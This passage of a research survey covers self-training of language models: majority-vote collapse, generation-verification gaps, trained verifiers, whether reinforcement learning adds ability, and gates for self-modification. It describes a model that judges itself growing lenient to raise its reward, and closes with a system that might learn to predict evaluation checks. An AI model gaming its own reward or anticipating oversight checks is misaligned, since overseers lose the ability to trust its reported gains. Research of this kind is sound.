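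Suppose half of the questions lean toward "yes" and half toward "no". Their effects on v cancel on average, but a random excess of "yes" votes moves v slightly, which makes "yes" a little more likely on every question and produces more "yes" votes. Meanwhile, the answer to each question becomes more certain and therefore less sensitive to v. The outcome depends on which process is faster, and each answer settles more slowly when there are more questions.

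With three votes per question, the average push on a question whose probability of "yes" is p is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

A small shared shift toward "yes" reinforces itself only on questions where p is between 0.21 and 0.79. Collapse then becomes likely above a critical number of questions,

N_c ≈ ln(1/s) / ( λ² ln(F_max / F_start) ),

where s is the size of the random imbalance, F_start is the push at the initial level of confidence and F_max is the largest possible push, about 0.096. With λ = 0.1 and initial majorities of 62%, the threshold in simulations was 536 questions. Halving λ roughly quadruples it. If every initial majority is above 79%, the model predicts no collapse with any number of questions.

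Ding tested the mechanism in a small transformer that compared the sums of two groups of three digits. One version was structured so that the weights could not shift all answers in the same direction, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared term to its output, it did collapse, in virtually every run if the term was strong enough. This is good evidence that the mechanism causes collapse in a small network. Predictions of whether a network would collapse, based on its properties before training, were right in 71% of cases, no more often than always predicting collapse.

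Adding a bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced over all questions stopped the network from giving one answer to everything. But its answers then followed another pattern unrelated to the task, and accuracy still fell to chance.

### Remedies

Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same training step on different test sets. Setting aside 1% of the training problems, with their known answers, was therefore enough to decide when to stop. This reintroduces a small amount of outside information.

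Another of their remedies needs no reference answers. The original model labels every question once by majority vote, and training uses those labels throughout. Accuracy was about as good as with continually updated votes, and training was much more stable. The wrong labels remain wrong, but the model can no longer increase its reward by changing the majority answer. Training only on the one-third of problems with the strongest initial agreement also prevented collapse over three passes through the data. That fits Ding's account, in which questions the model answers confidently resist the shared drift.

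Another option is a small training set, which suits a model that trains on the same questions it has to answer. He and colleagues trained a model this way on 40 competition problems, and its accuracy rose without later collapsing. However, stability doesn't ensure improvement. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports an experiment on AIME problems in which agreement rose faster than under training on the true answers, with no corresponding gain in accuracy.

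*Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased versions of each question, so that an answer earns a reward only if it stays the same when the question is reworded. In three Qwen models, the accuracy of its votes remained stable, while that of plain majority voting dropped sharply. As the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, such safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers, so an error that the model repeats when the question is reworded still earns a reward.

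Further training before reinforcement learning can also help. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 43,500 worked solutions with their full reasoning, after which majority-vote training improved the model, as it had previously failed to do. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not have this effect. The gains were largest when the model had first trained on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Both steps add outside knowledge, so self-training has more to sharpen.

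He and colleagues used the collapse as a test of how much a model would gain from training on true answers. For each of seven models, they counted the steps of majority-vote training before fewer than 1% of its rewards were accurate. Models that took more steps to reach that point also gained more from training on true answers, and the test used less than a fifth of the tokens that such training would have required.

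If the model judges its responses by reading them instead of counting votes, training can make its judgments less reliable. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a collapse in which the model approves almost everything. With a separate judge, the reward can rise only if the responses change, but when the same weights write and judge, it also rises if the model becomes more lenient. Ordinary training does not favor better answers over leniency.

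## How the gap between judging and generating limits self-improvement

A model can learn from its own judgments only if they favor answers that are better than its average one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, showed how to measure this before any training. The model writes many answers to each question and scores them itself. The scores then become weights w(x, y), for instance 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, which give a new distribution:

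π_w(y | x) proportional to π(y | x) × w(x, y).

The generation-verification gap is the gain from this reweighting,

gap = J(π_w) − J(π),

where J is the average quality of the answers, usually their accuracy. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and 75% of the answers it accepts are right, the gap on that question is 15 points. Training can then turn the gap into better first answers, minus whatever the new model fails to reproduce of π_w.

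Accurate verdicts do not guarantee a gap. Suppose a model answers every question correctly 90% of the time. If it accepts every answer, 90% of its verdicts are correct, but the gap is zero. If it accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, only 80% of its verdicts are correct, but 97% of the accepted answers are right, so the gap is 7 points. Even perfect verdicts don't help a model that always gets half of the questions right and always gets the other half wrong, because it never has both right and wrong answers to the same question to choose between. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that, in practice, the gain from using verdicts predicts how well a model does when it samples answers until it accepts one much better than the accuracy of the verdicts does.

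### Which models and tasks have shown a gap

Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from 2023 and 2024, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models gained nothing with nearly every judging method, but medium-sized and large models gained when they wrote out an assessment before giving a score. The study also measured a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. With some judging methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, while the unadjusted gap did not.

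Trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles gave very different results. The table shows the accuracy of three Qwen2 models and the gap, in points.

| Model | Trivia, accuracy / gap | Sudoku, accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 13.9 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 29.1 / 0.8 | 2.1 / −0.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 41.5 / 0.3 | 8.8 / 17.0 |

Song and colleagues expected no gap on trivia, since a model that has not learned a fact can neither state it nor check it. Sudoku puzzles are hard to solve and their solutions are easy to check, but only the largest models could check them well enough to benefit.

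In Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the gap also shrank to nearly zero after two or three rounds of training on GSM8K, and larger models did not take noticeably longer. Over the rounds, the models became more likely to find a right answer in a few attempts but less likely to find one when given many, so the small gap did not mean they had learned to answer everything correctly. Song and colleagues suspect that the models could not recognize some rare right answers and settled on wrong ones.

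Those models are now several generations old. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that later models trained for reasoning gain very little from checking their own solutions. Verifiers tend to accept wrong solutions that resemble what they would have written, so a model is bad at catching the errors it makes most often. Verification still produced larger gains in mathematics and logic than in factual recall.

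*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates the result for trivia. Eight open-weight models trained on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, learned to recognize a fact before they could state it. Later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could both state and recognize the best-documented facts, only recognize less documented ones, and do neither with the least documented.

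However, Davidson and colleagues mostly tested recognition by showing the model a candidate answer. Recognition helps self-training only if the model sometimes generates the right answer itself. Otherwise it has no right answer to select, and its gap, as Song and colleagues define it, is still zero.

### A model of the approach to a limit

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe how the gains run out. They track two measures of uncertainty. The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is the average of −log π(y | x) over ordinary answers. The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is the same average over selected answers. To select one, the model draws N answers, discards those it scores low, and keeps the one with the least uncertainty per token. Training on the selected answers then follows

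dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE, with E = kG − b and G = U_s − U_v.

Time t counts passes through the data, and G is the solver-verifier gap. A lower uncertainty counts as a greater capability, and α is larger than β, so the solver catches up. Subtracting one equation from the other gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b), whose solution is

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) e^(−k(α−β)t).

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially toward b/k, and the solver's uncertainty approaches

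U_s(0) − (G₀ − b/k) × α/(α − β).

If the solver starts at 100 and the verifier at 70, α is three times β, and b/k is 6, the solver ends at 64 and the verifier at 58.

Sun and colleagues derive this solution from equations they assume by analogy with potential energy in physics. They take E to be a straight line because plots of the gap against its rate of change looked roughly straight. The formula also implies, oddly, that a worse start leads to a better finish. If the solver starts at 110 instead of 100 and nothing else changes, it ends at 59 instead of 64. That would require α, β and k to be the same for both models, but in the paper's own comparison of three versions of a model with 1 billion weights, α was 146 for the least trained version and 16 for the most trained.

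This gap, G, also differs from Song and colleagues' generation-verification gap, which is a gain in accuracy. G is a difference in log-probability, and it is almost guaranteed to be positive because the selection favors answers the model is sure of. A model that picks its most confident mistakes would have a positive G and a negative generation-verification gap. The equations therefore predict when the model will stop becoming more certain, which may not be when it stops becoming more accurate.

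In the experiments, Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose during self-training from 30.3% to 45.1% on the MATH training questions and from 73.4% to 88.5% on the GSM8K training questions. Exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in its uncertainty over ten passes. But this is a weak test, since many curves that fall and then level off would fit ten points about as well. A stronger test would be to use the curves to predict the limit from the first few passes, a use the paper suggests.

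In the equations, outside data lowers the verifier's uncertainty, which widens the gap and moves the limit. If the verifier in the example above starts at 60 instead of 70, the solver reaches 49 instead of 64. To test this, Sun and colleagues replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Accuracy on MATH was 1.2 points higher than with pure self-training for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points higher for Llama 3.2 3B. On GSM8K, the differences were +0.1 and −0.8 points, respectively, probably because DeepSeek-V3's accuracy of 91% was hardly better than what the small models reached alone.

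An approximate solution of the equations implies that the timing of the outside data makes no difference. That was nearly true in three of the four cases. For Llama on MATH, however, adding the data at the start gave 53.5% and adding it in the eighth pass gave 51.3%, a large difference compared with the total gain of 3.4 points.

### Training the verifier

If a model's judgment limits how much it can improve itself, better judgment should let it improve further. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to judge their own solutions answered questions about as well as models trained to answer them, with much shorter reasoning.

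A verifier trained with an answer key can learn whether a solution is wrong, but not where the error is. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses this by applying self-distillation, described in the section on feedback, to the verifier. The informed copy of the verifier gets the reference solution along with the attempt, because comparing two solutions is easier than finding an error unaided. The ordinary verifier writes its own critiques and learns to match the informed copy on them, with an added reward for correct verdicts. In use, the generator revises its solution until the verifier accepts it or 20 rounds have passed.

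Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier, on problems that it solved rarely or never in 32 attempts. With a trained verifier, final-round accuracy on the never-solved mathematics problems reached 5.5%, about twice the accuracy with an untrained verifier. On the rarely solved ones, it was 27.4%, compared with 20.6% with an untrained verifier. The effect was greater on science questions, where accuracy rose from 1.5% to 21.0% on the never-solved set and from 11.5% to 42.4% on the rarely solved set, while an untrained verifier made almost no difference. Qwen3-32B scored lower than the 8B model with its trained verifier on all four sets, but it had only one attempt at each problem.

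The untrained verifier gave successive solutions higher scores, but their accuracy did not improve. Training made its verdicts more reliable and its criticism more useful. In one experiment, Wu and Raghunathan replaced all verdicts with true ones and varied only the criticism. On the occasionally solved mathematics problems, criticism from the untrained verifier added 5.2 points over only stating that the solution was wrong, and criticism from the trained verifier added another 3.2. Fine-tuning on criticism written by the informed copy did not help, which is consistent with the verifier needing training on its own text.

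The trained verifier can also help train the generator. Wu and Raghunathan started from a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. They let it revise its answers using the verifier's criticism and rewarded it for a correct final answer. The accuracy of its first attempts, made without any criticism, rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the others. The same amount of additional ordinary training produced no improvement. Most of this gain did not depend on the better verifier. When the generator criticized itself during training, its first attempts averaged 29.8% over both sets, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier and 23.7% before this training. The trained verifier's advantage was clearer after 20 rounds of revision, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% with self-criticism.

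So the verifier can improve, but in these experiments it did so with the help of reference solutions. This outside information moves the limit, roughly in line with Sun and colleagues' equations. It is still unclear how well the method works on problems without a known solution, where a better verifier would be most valuable.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Rewards from an answer key also bring in outside information, but they act only on answers the model already writes. Researchers therefore dispute whether such training adds ability or only makes existing answers more likely. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem follows the best-of-N formula with a perfect verifier.

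Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

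A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one sound solution. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the tokens in the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them. But they tested this on only two problems, and a high average probability per token is weak evidence that the model would ever write a particular long solution.

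Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but attribute it instead to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Training typically draws eight answers per problem. If one of them is right, the model's chance p of answering correctly is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further updates on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but they still concentrate probability on a few solutions and can make other problems harder to solve. In a run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

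After the same training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Failing 256 times does not prove that a problem is out of reach, since a model that solves it once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, by making the failed answers less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

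The full method gives most weight to such problems. On OlympiadBench, it raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at 78.5%, whereas plain policy-gradient training lowered pass@256 to 68.7%. On the 2025 AIME, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems. The results are good evidence that the narrowing is avoidable, but weaker evidence that the model learned to solve many problems it couldn't solve before.

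*ProRL* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve if it runs long enough. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, also cite longer, carefully controlled training as a reason for optimism, but their own method adds a teacher. In each of three rounds, they find the problems at the edge of what the model can solve in 256 attempts, fine-tune it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then apply reinforcement learning. Across five models, their method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher can extend the range of problems a model can solve, so these results do not settle what reinforcement learning can do by itself.

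Artificial tasks allow a cleaner test because the researcher knows what the model has seen. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses families of programming problems that the base model never solved in many attempts. Plain right-or-wrong rewards failed because there was no success to reinforce. With a modified training method, the models explored for a long time and then suddenly learned to solve the problems. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills in new ways, but worked well only if they had first learned the separate skills.

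*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a related argument that training on solvable parts of a task can build chains of reasoning the base model lacked. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes all of them about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it completes them 12% of the time. Training has only made existing steps more likely, but the model can now solve a problem it could not have solved in any practical number of attempts.

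The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes from a study of arithmetic that training changes a model's outputs but largely preserves its internal representations of reasoning errors.

The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 are evidence against any strong version of the skeptical view. In October, an internal Claude model found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). OpenAI refuted the same hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). A proof that passes such a check is not a lucky guess, and the models could not have copied it from their training data because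 nobody had written it.

But these results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The systems also differ from the models in the pass@k experiments in size, pretraining, tools and, above all, how much they search. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took about 10,000 agents 88 hours. That is a very large k, and a fair test would give a base model the same amount of search. Yue and colleagues' finding therefore seems to show a limit of fairly short training of small and medium-sized models, not a general ceiling.

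### Can a gate let through only improvements?

A system that rewrites its own code or weights needs a gate, a procedure that decides whether to adopt each proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the system can be any program, no computable gate can always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement and rejecting every other change.

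The proof scores a program 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and suppose a perfect gate exists. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code, so we can build a program q that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. If the gate accepts, q is no improvement on p, and if it rejects, q is an improvement, so the gate is wrong in both cases.

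The same argument works for any measure that depends only on a program's behavior and scores at least two programs differently. The result is close to Rice's theorem (1953) that no procedure can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. Moser and colleagues extend the result to a task that seems easier, in which the system only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one. Random decisions don't help if the gate's chance of error is at most one third. Keeping the gate's code secret makes a bad proposal harder to construct, but the proposal still exists.

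A gate for self-modifications should reject every bad change and accept every good one. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, because the gate can simply reject everything or accept everything. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine is based on a more useful gate, which accepts a change only with a proof that it is an improvement. Such a gate is safe if its proof system is sound, but it rejects infinitely many real improvements that cannot be proved in that system.

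The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that a gate will often be wrong or that self-improvement is impossible. It does not apply to a gate that consults a person, and it depends on programs being able to run for any length of time. If the gate allows each program T steps and considers a fixed number of proposals, it can run them all and pick one that scores higher, without ever being wrong about the score within T steps. The self-referring program then fails because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps.

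Real gates, such as test suites with time limits, are bounded in this way. The bounded score can rise while the true score falls. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of programs where each program solves one more task quickly than the previous one, but also fails one more task altogether. Here is the sequence for six tasks.

| Round | Solved within the limit (bounded score) | Solved only after the limit | Solved in all (true score) |
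|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The gate accepts every change, and each decision is correct by the gate's own measure. No program in the sequence refers to itself or is designed to deceive the gate. This kind of failure is a more realistic danger for language models trained in rounds than the self-referring program. It resembles the imperfect verifier whose acceptance rate kept rising while accuracy fell.

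A longer time limit would expose the loss in this example, since the slow successes would then count. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a short limit for routine decisions and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They do not say how fast the true score could fall between these checks if the system learned to predict them.
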